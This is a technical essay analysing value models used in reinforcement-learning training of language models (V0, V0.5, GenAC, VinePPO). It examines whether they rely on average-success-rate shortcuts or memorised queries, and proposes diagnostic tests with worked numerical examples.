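Because of the maximum, the estimate is zero when the gap between V0's prediction and the rollouts is no larger than 1/√k, and V0.5 then uses the prediction unchanged. When the gap is larger, V0.5 moves the baseline part of the way from the prediction towards the rollouts.

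Suppose V0 predicts 0.4, a success rate of 70%, and only one of four rollouts succeeds. Their mean reward is −0.5, so the gap is 0.9 and its square is 0.81. With k = 4,

estimated Δ² = 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56

w = 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.25) = 0.69

b = 0.69 × (−0.5) + 0.31 × 0.4 = −0.22

The baseline b corresponds to a success rate of 39%, between V0's estimate of 70% and the observed 25%. The successful rollout has an advantage of 1.22, and each failure has an advantage of −0.78. V0.5 then divides these advantages by √(1 − b²), its estimate of the rewards' standard deviation.

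Unlike GRPO, this method can learn from a group in which every rollout fails. If V0 predicts −0.6 (a 20% success rate) and all four rollouts fail, the gap is 0.4, which passes the test. The baseline stays at −0.6, so each failure has an advantage of −0.4 before scaling.

Zhang and colleagues say that a gap above the threshold "exceeds any theoretically plausible statistical noise". This is far too strong, because 1/√k is at most a little over one standard error for most queries and exactly one at a success rate of 50%. If the true success rate in the example were 70%, V0.5 would still reject the prediction 32% of the time with four rollouts.

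The theory also treats w as fixed, but V0.5 calculates it from the same rollouts whose advantages it then computes. Zeng and colleagues avoid bias in the updates by leaving each rollout out of its own baseline, but V0.5 doesn't do this. Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting bias in the baseline is at most 1/√k, but with four rollouts that limit is 0.5, or 25 percentage points of success rate. Their argument that a smaller baseline error reduces the variance of updates also assumes that the baseline doesn't depend on the rollout.

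### Buying more rollouts

When the rollouts disagree with V0, V0.5 can sample more of them. Using the best weight, with 1/k for the noise, the estimated error after k rollouts is

Δ² / (kΔ² + 1)

Zhang and colleagues give each rollout a cost c and continue while the expected reduction in error is worth more than c. They replace the exact reduction with a slightly smaller expression that is easier to solve, and arrive at the rule to stop once

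k ≥ 1/√c − 1/Δ²

with the estimated Δ² in place of the true one. They set c to 0.0039, so 1/√c is about 16 and no query gets more than 16 rollouts. After the first four, a gap of more than 0.58 is enough to ask for more. The trainer adds two at a time and repeats the calculation, but stops for the whole batch when fewer than a quarter of the queries need more.

In the example, the estimated Δ² is 0.56 and the target is 16 − 1.8, or about 14 rollouts. If the next two both succeed, three of the six are successes and the mean is 0. The gap between this mean and V0's prediction of 0.4 is now just below the threshold of 0.41. V0.5 therefore accepts the original prediction, raises the baseline from −0.22 to 0.4, and stops sampling. The final baseline is equivalent to a 70% success rate, although only three of the six rollouts succeeded.

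Stopping at the first agreement favours V0, because V0.5 can retest a wrong prediction several times if it fails but never rechecks one that passes after four rollouts.

### V0.5 in training

For the experiments, Zhang and colleagues retrained V0 on records from more policies, including Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. Retraining used about 424,000 training pairs and took 40 hours on 128 GPUs. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on DAPO-Math-17k, drawing V0's 256-pair context from the policy's latest 512 outcomes. This policy was one of the three policies that supplied training data for the original V0, so the experiment doesn't show how well V0.5 works with an unfamiliar policy.

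V0.5 learned faster than GRPO and DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards uniform groups. Zhang and colleagues reported an improvement of over 10% in final accuracy, apparently on only some of the six maths benchmarks. V0.5's updates were also smaller and steadier, and its policy kept producing more varied answers. Even without generating extra rollouts, V0.5 with groups of four or eight beat GRPO with groups of 16.

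It is unclear how much of this gain comes from V0. The researchers kept the total number of rollouts per step constant, so V0.5 with groups of four trained on four times as many queries per step as GRPO. They did not test GRPO with the same group size and number of queries. GRPO also had a small penalty for moving away from the original policy, while V0.5 had none. A comparison with Zeng and colleagues' method would be especially useful, because that method combines rollouts with an average that takes almost no compute.

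With only one or two rollouts per query, training failed to converge. Zhang and colleagues explain that with k rollouts, changing one outcome moves the mean by 2/k, which exceeds the test's threshold of 1/√k when k is less than four. If V0 correctly predicts 0.8 (a 90% success rate), one success and one failure give a mean of 0, which differs from the prediction by 0.8 and exceeds the threshold of 0.71. Three successes in four give a difference of 0.3, below the threshold of 0.5.

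The dependence between a rollout and its own baseline is also worst in small groups. Suppose V0 predicts 0.8 and the only rollout fails. V0.5 gives that rollout a weight of 0.69, which lowers the baseline to −0.44. The failure's advantage is then −0.56 when it should be −1.8, while a success would still get +0.2. As a result, the average advantage is +0.12 instead of 0, and the policy learns much less from its rare failures.

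### Can the test catch the context shortcut?

V0.5 should in principle limit the damage if V0 just repeats the checkpoint's success rate, because the new rollouts are for the actual query. For the weak checkpoint, such a V0 always predicts a 30% success rate, which is −0.4 on V0.5's scale. With four rollouts, V0.5 rejects this prediction if none or at least three succeed. The table shows how often that happens.

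| Query | True success rate | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|---|
| One for which the prediction is right | 0.3 | 32% |
| Easy | 0.5 | 38% |
| Hard | 0.1 | 66% |

On easy queries, the test rejects the wrong prediction barely more often than it would reject a correct one. It does better on hard queries, but still accepts the wrong prediction about a third of the time. With 16 rollouts for every query, it would reject a correct prediction 27% of the time, and a wrong one 77% of the time on easy queries and 79% on hard ones. But V0.5 generates more than four rollouts only after the first four differ clearly from V0's prediction.

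A rejection also corrects only part of the error. When all four rollouts on a hard query fail, the baseline falls from the equivalent of a 30% success rate to 21%, still above the true rate of 10%. The next table gives the mean squared error of several baselines for this checkpoint after four rollouts, measured in success rates.

| Baseline | Easy queries | Hard queries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
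| Mean of the four rollouts | 0.063 | 0.023 | 0.043 |
| Checkpoint success rate | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| V0.5 if V0 repeats the checkpoint success rate | 0.044 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Equal mix of rollout mean and checkpoint success rate | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.021 |
| V0.5 if V0 predicts each query correctly | 0.018 | 0.004 | 0.011 |

When V0 relies on the shortcut, V0.5 is still better than the rollouts alone, but it achieves only about 30% of the improvement that correct predictions would bring. An equal mix of V0's predictions and the rollouts does better with the same information, because V0.5's test often gives the rollouts no weight.

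The shortcut can also waste rollouts. If the weak checkpoint cannot solve a query, a prediction of 30% keeps V0.5 sampling until it has 14 failures, provided the rest of the batch also needs more rollouts. A prediction of 10% would pass the test after four failures.

The test is much more informative over a whole batch. If half of the queries are easy and half are hard, V0.5 should reject the repeated average for about 52% of queries after four rollouts. If every query had a true success rate of 30%, it would reject the average for only 32%. With 512 queries, the standard error is about two points, so the difference would be obvious. Correct predictions for the easy and hard queries would lower the rejection rate to about 9%. Zhang and colleagues do not report this rate, although V0.5 already performs the test on every query. A high rate could have other causes, but if V0 also gave nearly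 the same prediction for every query, the context shortcut would be the likely explanation.

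## Does the value model judge the query or the policy?

V0 uses both the query and the policy's record. Even when Zhang and colleagues trained it without the ranking loss, it was far from relying on the record alone. It is less clear whether V0 learns what a particular policy is good at, because a value model can do well on all the published measures by adding the policy's general ability to the query's general difficulty.

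### What the two accuracy measures detect

A value model that uses only historical success rates has a within-checkpoint AUC of exactly 0.5, but its cross-checkpoint accuracy can be high because the checkpoint with the better average usually does better on any given query. A value model that predicts only query difficulty ranks a checkpoint's queries well but gives every checkpoint the same score on a given query. Zhang and colleagues put the cross-checkpoint accuracy of such a model at about 50%, the same as guessing, though it is 0% if ties count as mistakes.

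The two measures can also move in opposite directions. For the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, Zhang and colleagues updated an ordinary value model step by step as the policy trained. It had an AUC of 0.840 and a cross-checkpoint accuracy of 67.5%. A value model that they retrained from scratch at every step had a lower AUC, 0.757, but a higher accuracy, 87.6%. It had less time to learn about queries, but everything it learned was about the current policy. (A high AUC can also come from remembering particular queries, so held-out queries give a fairer test.)

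V0's evaluation lacks two useful controls. The first is the pure shortcut's cross-checkpoint accuracy on the same pairs, which is needed to interpret V0's 84%. The second is the AUC of a good difficulty-only predictor. The closest substitute is a 72-billion-parameter reward model that scored each query without any information about the policy and had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.69. But it was not trained on these policies' results, and its scores may reflect a different kind of difficulty. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) distinguishes how hard people find a question from how often a given language model answers it correctly.

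### The residual test

Zhang and colleagues also check whether V0's errors depend on either success rate. They subtract each outcome from the prediction and compute two rank correlations:

checkpoint half = rank correlation of (prediction − outcome) with μ(C)

query half = rank correlation of (prediction − outcome) with D_x

Here μ(C) is the checkpoint success rate and D_x is the query success rate. A rank correlation uses only the order of the numbers and runs from −1 to 1. Zhang and colleagues say the checkpoint half measures dependence on the policy's identity. If both halves settle near zero, they conclude that the value model has moved from shortcuts to "robust causal reasoning".

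The two-checkpoint example, with average success rates of 30% and 70%, shows why this conclusion doesn't follow. A calibrated pure shortcut predicts 0.3 for every query at the weak checkpoint. Its error is +0.3 on the 70% of rollouts that fail and −0.7 on the 30% that succeed, so its average error is zero. The errors for the strong checkpoint also average to zero. The linear correlation between the errors and μ(C) is therefore exactly zero, and the rank correlation is about 0.02.

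The query half does catch the shortcut. On easy queries, the average prediction is 0.5 and the average success rate is 0.7, so the errors average −0.2. On hard queries they average +0.2. The covariance with D_x is −0.04, and the standard deviations are 0.2 for D_x and 0.458 for the errors, so

linear correlation = −0.04 / (0.2 × 0.458) = −0.44

The table compares four value models on this example, using single rollouts as the outcomes for the AUC and for the rank correlations.

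| Prediction | Within-checkpoint AUC | Cross-checkpoint accuracy | Checkpoint half | Query half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% at best | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Checkpoint success rate | 0.50 | 100% | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| Query success rate | 0.74 | 50% at best | −0.44 | 0.02 |
| True success rates | 0.74 | 100% | −0.09 | −0.09 |

The checkpoint half penalises a value model that ignores or exaggerates the differences between checkpoints, but not one that captures only those differences. The pure shortcut scores closer to zero on it than perfect predictions. When a checkpoint usually succeeds, a perfect prediction produces many small negative errors and a few large positive ones. These cancel in an average but not in a ranking, which ignores their size. When the outcomes are averages of ten rollouts, the perfect model's correlations shrink to about −0.02, and the shortcut's linear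 correlation with D_x strengthens to −0.84. So the query half can be a sensitive test if the outcomes are not too noisy.

Zhang and colleagues plotted both correlations during V0's training, and both moved towards zero. For the query half, this is evidence against a pure shortcut. They compared V0 with a version in which they also trained the TabPFN component, and that version's correlations stayed away from zero. But they did not plot a version trained without the ranking loss, so the chart can't show whether that loss caused the movement towards zero.

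### What a longer record adds

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of past outcomes in the capability context.

| Pairs in the context | Within-checkpoint AUC | Cross-checkpoint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.538 | 76.5% |
| 64 | 0.553 | 77.6% |
| 128 | 0.589 | 80.4% |
| 256 | 0.705 | 83.9% |
| 512 | 0.733 | 85.6% |

With 32 pairs, V0 behaves much like a pure shortcut. Cross-checkpoint accuracy rises with longer records, but a better estimate of the average is enough to explain this, and a pure shortcut would improve in the same way. For example, if two checkpoints have success rates near 50% that differ by five points, averages of 32 outcomes rank them correctly about 65% of the time, and averages of 512 outcomes about 95% of the time.

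The rise in AUC can't come from the average, so V0 must be making better use of the query. Zhang and colleagues think that a context of 256 pairs is dense enough to represent the policy's identity. A simpler possibility is that a longer record helps TabPFN infer which columns of its table predict success, which it would do even if the same queries were hard for every policy. V0 may be learning what this policy is good at, or only which kinds of maths problem are hard in general.

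AUC rises most between 128 and 256 pairs, and the main experiments used 256. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they trained a separate adapter for each size. If they trained one at 256 and used it for every size, the mismatch could explain some of the poor results with shorter records.

### What the ranking loss adds

The best evidence on whether ordinary training produces the context shortcut is a comparison of four training losses.

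| Training loss | Within-checkpoint AUC | Cross-checkpoint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 0.686 | 78.3% |
| Ranking within checkpoints | 0.578 | 61.1% |
| Ranking within and between checkpoints | 0.621 | 84.8% |
| Ranking within checkpoints, plus cross-entropy | 0.705 | 83.9% |

With cross-entropy alone, the AUC is well above the 0.5 that the shortcut would give. Adding the ranking loss raises it by only 0.019, and Zhang and colleagues give no error bars. For one checkpoint with 100 solved and 100 failed test queries, the standard error of an AUC around 0.7 is nearly 0.04. Averaging over hundreds of checkpoints reduces this error, but not by much if every checkpoint is tested on the same queries.

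The ranking loss was useful, but probably not mainly because it removed a shortcut. If cross-entropy had left V0 relying on the average, the ranking loss should have raised the AUC a lot and cross-checkpoint accuracy hardly at all, since a model that uses the shortcut already does well on cross-checkpoint accuracy. But cross-checkpoint accuracy rose by 5.6 points.

Training on within-checkpoint ranking alone doesn't reward the model for learning the average, but the AUC was only 0.578, below the 0.621 that TabPFN achieved with raw embeddings and no adapter. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor result to overfitting, which seems right and suggests that overfitting was a bigger obstacle than the shortcut. Cross-checkpoint accuracy was also low, at 61.1%, as expected from their second theorem, since this loss doesn't constrain the overall level of a checkpoint's scores.

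### Ability plus difficulty

An AUC above 0.5 shows that a value model uses the query. Zhang and colleagues attribute any such gain to the interaction between query and context, but general difficulty alone can produce it. In the invented example below, policy A is better than policy B at everything except geometry. The predictions come from a Rasch model, which adds one ability per policy to one difficulty level per query.

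| Query | A's success rate | B's success rate | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Algebra | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Geometry | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, both policies solve arithmetic and algebra and fail the other two. For each policy, the predictions rank the solved queries above the failed ones, so the within-checkpoint AUC is 1. Cross-checkpoint accuracy is 75%. The errors average zero for each policy and for each query, so they have no linear correlation with either success rate. Yet the model wrongly predicts that A is better at geometry, and more data would not fix this, because the model has only one number for each policy.

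V0's cross-checkpoint accuracy of 83.9% doesn't rule this out. If the weaker checkpoint did better in 16% of the test pairs, a value model could get all of them wrong and still reach 84%.

Such reversals are common even within one training run. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) tracked success rates on individual queries while training small language models with a version of GRPO. Only 4.3% to 6.5% of the maths queries improved at some point and never detectably declined, though the rest include queries that never changed. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the final success rate on a maths query was on average 17.5 points below the best that any checkpoint had reached on it.

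Most of this gap was probably real forgetting. Picking the best of several noisy measurements exaggerates such a gap, but it fell to 4.5 points when Shen and colleagues mixed the policy's earlier correct answers back into training. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar effect: after further training, a model could get 6.1% to 16% of the questions that the base model had answered correctly wrong, even though overall performance improved.

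### Testing for reversals

A direct test would use pairs of policies whose order reverses between two queries. If policy A does better on an algebra query and policy B does better on a geometry query, the value model passes if it ranks them correctly on both. A pure shortcut cannot pass. Neither can a model that only adds ability to difficulty, because it puts the policy with the higher ability ahead on both queries. Random guessing would pass a quarter of the time, so a pass rate well above 25% would show that the value model has learned about the policies' particular strengths.

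The tester would have to check that the reversals are real. If two identical policies each have a 50% chance of solving each of two queries, ten rollouts per policy on each query will produce a reversal by chance 34% of the time. The tester can find reversals with one set of rollouts and confirm them with another. Policies from different model families would make the best candidates, since Cakiroglu and colleagues found clear differences in particular strengths only after they combined two sizes of model.

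A related test needs no reversals. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, developed it for models that combine text and images. They run a trained model on every combination of text and image, including mismatched ones, and use the averages to build the closest approximation that only adds a text score to an image score. For V0, the equivalent would be

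additive score(x, C) = average score of x over all checkpoints + average score of C over all queries − overall average

If V0's results stayed the same with these scores in place of its own, it would have learned nothing useful beyond ability and difficulty.

Hessel and Lee first checked that the method works on tasks that require combining picture and text. On two sets of questions about pictures, accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% and from 60.3% to 41.0%. They then tried seven tasks whose designers had not balanced them to require that combination, such as predicting a post's popularity from its picture and caption. Accuracy often hardly fell, even where a complex model had beaten a simple additive one. A complex model can therefore do better without relying on the combination, so V0's lead over its baselines isn't evidence that it has learned particular strengths.

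The test would take about three hours to run on V0. About 740 checkpoints and 200 test queries make 148,000 combinations, and Zhang and colleagues report a speed of eight predictions in 0.6 seconds.

### Swapping and shuffling

Another approach is to keep the query and give V0 the record of a different policy with the same average success rate but different strengths. If the averages differed, as they would in most swaps, even a model that relied only on the average would change its prediction.

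The routing experiments by Zhang and colleagues already include two models with similar average success rates but different strengths. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B average 42.7% and 43.3% over twelve benchmarks. The larger model leads by 51.4% to 28.3% on Minerva Math but trails by 23.0% to 40.3% on AMC 2023. Its scores of about 1% on the AIME competitions suggest that a length limit cut off its answers, but a router would still need to account for that. Given records that cover all twelve benchmarks, a value model that used only historical success rates would predict nearly the same value for a Minerva problem with either record, although the correct predictions differ by 23 points on average.

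This swap would also show why V0 improves with a longer record. If V0 uses the record only to learn which problems are hard in general, another policy's record with the same average success rate should work about as well. If V0 uses the record to learn about the policy, the swap should lower its AUC.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) uses a similar design to study models that control robots from images and instructions. In training, each task always came with its own visual cue, so a model could follow the cue and ignore the instruction. The test paired one task's instruction with another task's cue and measured whether the model's internal representation of its action more closely resembled the instruction or the cue. Across 21 combinations of model and camera set-up, this measure correlated strongly with how much the models relied on the shortcut.

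Shuffling the test queries would show how much a value model depends on the query. The tester keeps each checkpoint's outcomes but computes the predictions from other queries, chosen at random. In the two-checkpoint example, the pure shortcut's loss stays at 0.88 bits because its predictions don't change, while the loss of a model that predicts the true success rates rises from 0.73 to 1.05 bits. A difficulty-only predictor's loss would also rise, from 0.88 to 1.13 bits. The test can therefore rule out a pure shortcut, but it can't show that a model has learned a policy's strengths.

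The tester could also shuffle the outcomes among the 256 queries in the record, changing which queries succeeded but not how many. The average and a Rasch model's estimate of ability would stay the same, because for a fixed set of queries both depend only on the total number of successes. Any change in V0's predictions must then come from the pattern of successes and failures. Since that pattern contains information about general difficulty as well as about the policy, the result would be easiest to interpret alongside the equal-average swap.

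### Two meanings of "reasoning"

Zhang and colleagues call the information that the query adds to the context "causal reasoning", though V0 writes no intermediate steps. The quantity measures how informative the predictions are, not how the value model arrives at them. A lookup table of the four true success rates in the two-checkpoint example would provide all 0.15 bits. A value model could also gain some of this information by learning that policies tend to fail long questions, even if the length doesn't cause the failures.

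GenAC's value model writes out its reasoning. In one example from Shan and colleagues, the policy had to find where two curves have parallel tangents. The value model gave the correct opening steps a value of 0.6. When the policy then wrongly rejected a valid solution, the value model identified the mistake and lowered the value to 0.1. But written reasoning doesn't rule out the shortcut, because a value model could write a long analysis and then output the success rate given in its prompt. The swap and shuffle tests would therefore be as useful for GenAC as for V0.

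### Evidence from other research groups

No independent group appears to have replicated V0's results. In the V0.5 paper, Zhang and colleagues, largely the same team that developed V0, acknowledge that V0 can give biased predictions on unfamiliar or very complex queries. Shan and colleagues did not test V0. They mention it as a separate line of work because it applies only before the answer begins.

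The closest independent evidence is older than V0. In *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) used features of a question and a new language model's results on about 100 reference questions to predict whether the model would answer the question correctly. The first of their two collections of results covered 14 OpenAI models on 22 reasoning datasets, with four versions of GPT-4 held back for testing. The second covered 30 models from many companies, with those from Anthropic and Meta held back.

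Their study included the difficulty-only control that the V0 study lacks. One baseline pooled the results of all the training models and ignored which model it was judging. Another used only the new model's 100 results. Pacchiardi and colleagues computed the AUC separately for each test model, so knowing a model's average couldn't help. When the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, the combined predictor almost always matched or beat both baselines. Where it beat the pooled baseline, it had probably learned something about the particular model, because both had information about general difficulty.

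The advantage was less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of question. Pacchiardi and colleagues tested seven splits of the data, each holding out whole categories, such as arithmetic or legal questions. In four, at least one baseline beat the combined predictor, which they think had overfitted to the training questions. In most of those cases, every method did poorly, even predictors trained on thousands of the new model's own results.

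## Does the value model remember queries it has seen?

If a query recurs, a value model can also take the shortcut of memorizing how often policies solved it and predicting that rate. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in an ordinary value model, whose predictions were little better than guessing on queries it had not seen. V0 did better on new queries, but its advantage over guessing was still only about half as large as on queries it had seen.

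### How queries come back

Training usually goes through the same queries several times. V0's policies trained on about 17,000 maths problems. If each sample is one query, 247 checkpoints at 1,024 samples each come to about 15 passes through those problems. V0's own training data also repeat queries, because they combine results from many checkpoints. With 150,000 to 590,000 examples, the average query would appear 9 to 35 times.

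A remembered success rate stays accurate for a while because policies change slowly. If a policy's success rate rises by half a percentage point per step and neighbouring checkpoints are two steps apart, the rate from one checkpoint is off by only about one percentage point at the next. To use the remembered rate, the value model only has to recognise the query, which it can do from an unusual name or number in the text without having learned what makes the query hard.

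A random split of the data can hide whether a value model is remembering queries. Suppose a policy answers each query ten times, and a researcher puts a random fifth of all rollouts in the test set. A test rollout's query is missing from the training set only if the other nine rollouts for that query are also in the test set, which has a probability of 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. Now suppose half of the queries have a success rate of 0.9 and half 0.1, and the text of a query doesn't show which rate it has. A lookup table built from the training rollouts would rank a successful test rollout above a failed one about 90% of the time, but it would do no better than chance on new queries.

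Other ways of splitting the data can leak queries as well:

| What the researcher divides at random | What a value model can still look up |
|---|---|
| Rollouts | The same checkpoint's other rollouts on the query |
| Pairs of checkpoint and query | Other checkpoints' results on the query |
| Checkpoints | Neighbouring checkpoints' results on the query |
| Queries | Nothing about that query |

Only the last split tests whether a value model can judge a new query. That split can still leak if the collection contains near-duplicates, such as the same problem with different numbers.

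### V0 on recurring and withheld queries

Zhang and colleagues ran two tests of V0. One imitates an ordinary training run, in which V0 may have trained on a test query's results from earlier checkpoints. The stricter test keeps the test queries out of V0's training entirely. The table gives the within-checkpoint AUC.

| Value model | Test queries | 1.5B policy | 4B policy | 7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
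| Query's success rate in the previous epoch | Recurring | 0.835 | 0.860 | 0.728 |
| Ordinary value model | Recurring | 0.840 | 0.898 | 0.830 |
| V0 | Recurring | 0.913 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| Ordinary value model | Withheld | 0.560 | 0.512 | 0.527 |
| V0 | Withheld | 0.710 | 0.689 | 0.693 |

For the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, looking up a query's success rate from the previous epoch works about as well as the ordinary value model. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, the value model is 0.10 ahead. A network trained on the same query in several epochs can average the results, which removes some of the noise in a single epoch's rate. The value model's AUC on withheld queries is 0.527, where chance is 0.5. This suggests that most of its lead came from remembering success rates more accurately rather than from understanding the queries.

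The results from the first epoch point the same way, because the policy has not yet repeated any queries.

| Value model | 1.5B policy, first epoch / all epochs | 4B policy | 7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value model | 0.708 / 0.840 | 0.731 / 0.898 | 0.637 / 0.830 |
| New value model trained from scratch at every step | 0.769 / 0.757 | 0.703 / 0.710 | 0.692 / 0.701 |
| Average of the 64 most similar queries | 0.692 / 0.818 | 0.652 / 0.861 | 0.683 / 0.754 |
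| V0 | 0.887 / 0.913 | 0.893 / 0.904 | 0.883 / 0.879 |

The ordinary value model does much better once later epochs are included. The model that starts afresh at every step keeps nothing from earlier epochs and hardly changes. The nearest-neighbour method also improves, which is harder to explain. It keeps only the latest 2,048 results, far fewer than an epoch's 17,000 queries, and a single remembered query would make up only a small part of an average over 64.

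V0's steady results don't rule out memorisation. A query that is new to the policy at one checkpoint can already be in V0's training data for the previous checkpoint. V0's AUC was also above 0.85 at the first step, so it must have learned from earlier data. If that data included results from the other two policies, which trained on the same problems, V0 could have learned which queries were hard before this policy had tried them.

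### What the drops show

The ordinary value model's drop shows that what it learned about its training queries was almost useless for new ones. Other value models in PPO may memorise less, because Zhang and colleagues retrained all of this model's weights at every step, with five passes over the data each time, which gave it an unusually good chance to memorise.

Falling back on the policy's average does not seem to explain all of the ordinary value model's errors. A value model that did this should still order checkpoints fairly well, but on withheld queries for the 4-billion-parameter policy, the ordinary value model got the order right only 30% of the time. Its calibration errors for the three policies were 0.267, 0.474 and 0.583, all above 0.25, the highest error possible from always answering 0.5.

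However, these errors may not be on a scale from 0 to 1. The reported error for the previous epoch's success rates is 0.776 on the 7-billion-parameter policy. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error that large would put most predictions near the opposite end from the truth, which is hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.728.

V0 kept an AUC of about 0.70 on queries it had never trained on, so memorization can't explain all of its accuracy. The result on unseen queries also better indicates how V0 would perform as a router, since most user queries will be new. Zhang and colleagues report that its AUC also held up on harder competition problems and on general science questions.

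The drop of about 0.20 may not accurately measure how much V0 had memorised, because the two tests use different queries. V0's cross-checkpoint accuracy also fell, from 88–96% to 80–90%, even though remembering one success rate per query can't improve that accuracy. V0 may have remembered something more detailed, such as how strong a policy had to be to solve a particular query, or the withheld queries may have been harder to predict. A cleaner test would be to train one V0 with some queries withheld, then score it at the same checkpoints on withheld and familiar queries of similar difficulty.

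V0's design limits memorisation by keeping most of its weights fixed. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its adapter with a conventional multilayer network, validation performance peaked at training step 4 instead of step 39, and the AUC fell from 0.705 to 0.618. Training TabPFN along with the adapter lowered the AUC to 0.594. The adapter can still memorise queries, because each query's embedding is nearly unique and the adapter adjusts its probes to each one.

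### GenAC on unfamiliar datasets

Shan and colleagues compared GenAC's value model with an ordinary one on four datasets. Both models had trained on maths problems from one of the four, DeepScaleR. The other three were MATH 500, the AIME 2024 competition and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table gives the mean squared error.

| Dataset | Ordinary value model | GenAC | Reduction |
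|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20% |
| MATH 500 | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52% |
| GPQA | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48% |

Shan and colleagues conclude that GenAC relies on patterns that transfer between datasets and less on memorising its training data. The experiment can't establish this, because the DeepScaleR problems in the test were also new to both value models. All four rows test new queries and differ in subject and difficulty.

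Difficulty has a large effect on these errors. If a policy's chance of success is at most 10% at every point in its answers, a value model that always outputs 0 has a squared error of at most 0.01. This may be why both value models have lower errors on AIME 2024 and GPQA than on the dataset they trained on. Dividing each error by the variance of the true values would allow a fairer comparison. GenAC's absolute advantage also doesn't grow steadily as the problems become less familiar. It is 0.014 on DeepScaleR, 0.052 on MATH 500 and 0.028 on both AIME 2024 and GPQA.

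Memorisation across epochs probably doesn't explain why GenAC's policy did better than the one trained with an ordinary value model. The main training run used 25,600 problems in 200 steps of 128, so each came up only once. Shan and colleagues could look for memorisation in the earlier stage by comparing errors on the 12,800 problems used to prepare the value models with errors on the 1,024 test problems from the same collection.

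### What PPO's value networks learn

The idea that PPO's value networks memorise goes back at least to *VinePPO* (2024). *VinePPO* proposed replacing the value network with direct sampling: the policy continues each partial answer nine times, and the share of successes becomes the value. Training covered each maths dataset eight times, with eight rollouts per question each time, so the value network had many chances to memorise.

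To check the value network of a 7-billion-parameter policy, the researchers sampled 256 continuations from each reasoning step and compared the network's prediction with the fraction that succeeded. The share of predictions within 0.05 of that fraction started low and rose to 65% during training, compared with 70% to 90% for direct sampling. They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the network scored the best one highest. For most of training, it did so only slightly more often than chance.

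The value network's errors grew as an answer went on. *VinePPO* hypothesises that the network can rely on memory for the opening steps, which resemble the training data, but not for later steps, which vary too much. A value network that doesn't memorise could produce the same pattern. For example, it might correctly estimate a new query's success rate at 0.5 but be unable to update that estimate as the answer develops. Its error would be zero at the start. By the end, the true value is either 0 or 1, so a prediction of 0.5 would always be wrong by 0.5. Repeating the measurement on new questions would separate the two explanations, since memory should no longer help with the opening steps.

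Manvi and colleagues found a different pattern in a value model trained for only one pass over its data. Its squared error was 0.05 in the last third of an answer, far lower than in the earlier parts. They measured only nine points in each of 16 answers, and the policies and answer lengths differ from those in *VinePPO*, so the single pass may not be the reason for the difference.

The value network in *VinePPO* looked well trained by the usual measure, explained variance:

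explained variance = 1 − variance of (reward − prediction) / variance of reward

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for a constant. The value network scored between 0.7 and 0.9, although it could hardly distinguish a good next step from a bad one. A model can get both results by remembering each query's success rate. If half of the queries have a success rate of 0.95 and half 0.05, a lookup table of these rates has an explained variance of 0.81, even though it gives every possible next step for a given query the same score.

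Explained variance is still useful as a warning. *EVPO* (2026) reports that whether it is positive or negative reliably predicts whether a value model helps or hurts training. This is expected, because a negative score means that the predictions add noise. A high score is less informative. Qi and colleagues found that one can also occur when the training target includes the value model's own earlier predictions. Explained variance measured against that target can approach 1 while the policy's training remains unstable. They avoided this by using the final reward as the target.

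Qi and colleagues also tested extreme repetition, with 1,460 problems and about 1.5 million rollouts, or roughly 1,050 per problem. Giving the value model the reference answers made the policy learn these problems faster, but the policy's accuracy on AIME 2025 peaked earlier and then declined. They describe this as overfitting, but a policy can overfit to a small set of problems even if its value model is accurate.

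More recent work has found causes of failure that don't involve memory. In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a policy hits its length limit before finishing an answer. Some trainers discard these unfinished answers. Suppose a policy finishes half of its answers and gets 80% of those right, while unfinished answers earn nothing. A value model trained only on finished answers learns a value of 0.8, but the true value is 0.4. If the policy's updates also leave out unfinished answers, the policy has no direct incentive to finish. In one of their experiments, almost every answer eventually ran over the limit.

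The other cause is uneven noise. For a given query, the average squared size of the value model's update is proportional to

(prediction − true value)² + variance of the reward

With a true value of 0.5 and a prediction of 0.6, the first term (the squared prediction error) is 0.01 and the second (the variance of the reward) is 0.25. Most of the update is noise, and queries with the most variable rewards have the most influence. Zhou and colleagues gave those queries less weight, kept unfinished answers in the value model's training data, and used smaller batches for its updates. Training became stable on coding, maths and search tasks, with one run per method on each. The coding experiment used only 200 problems, each repeated about every 12 updates, so its value model could have memorised them. None of the three changes targeted memorisation, which suggests that it wasn't the main cause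 of the instability.

An ordinary value model may also do badly on new problems partly because it can't solve them and so lacks the correct answer. Manvi and colleagues trained value models to copy the predictions of their main value model, so that the targets didn't contain the noise of single rewards. On new rollouts, a copy given no extra information had a correlation of only 0.57 with the original, compared with 0.70 for a copy that also received the correct answer.

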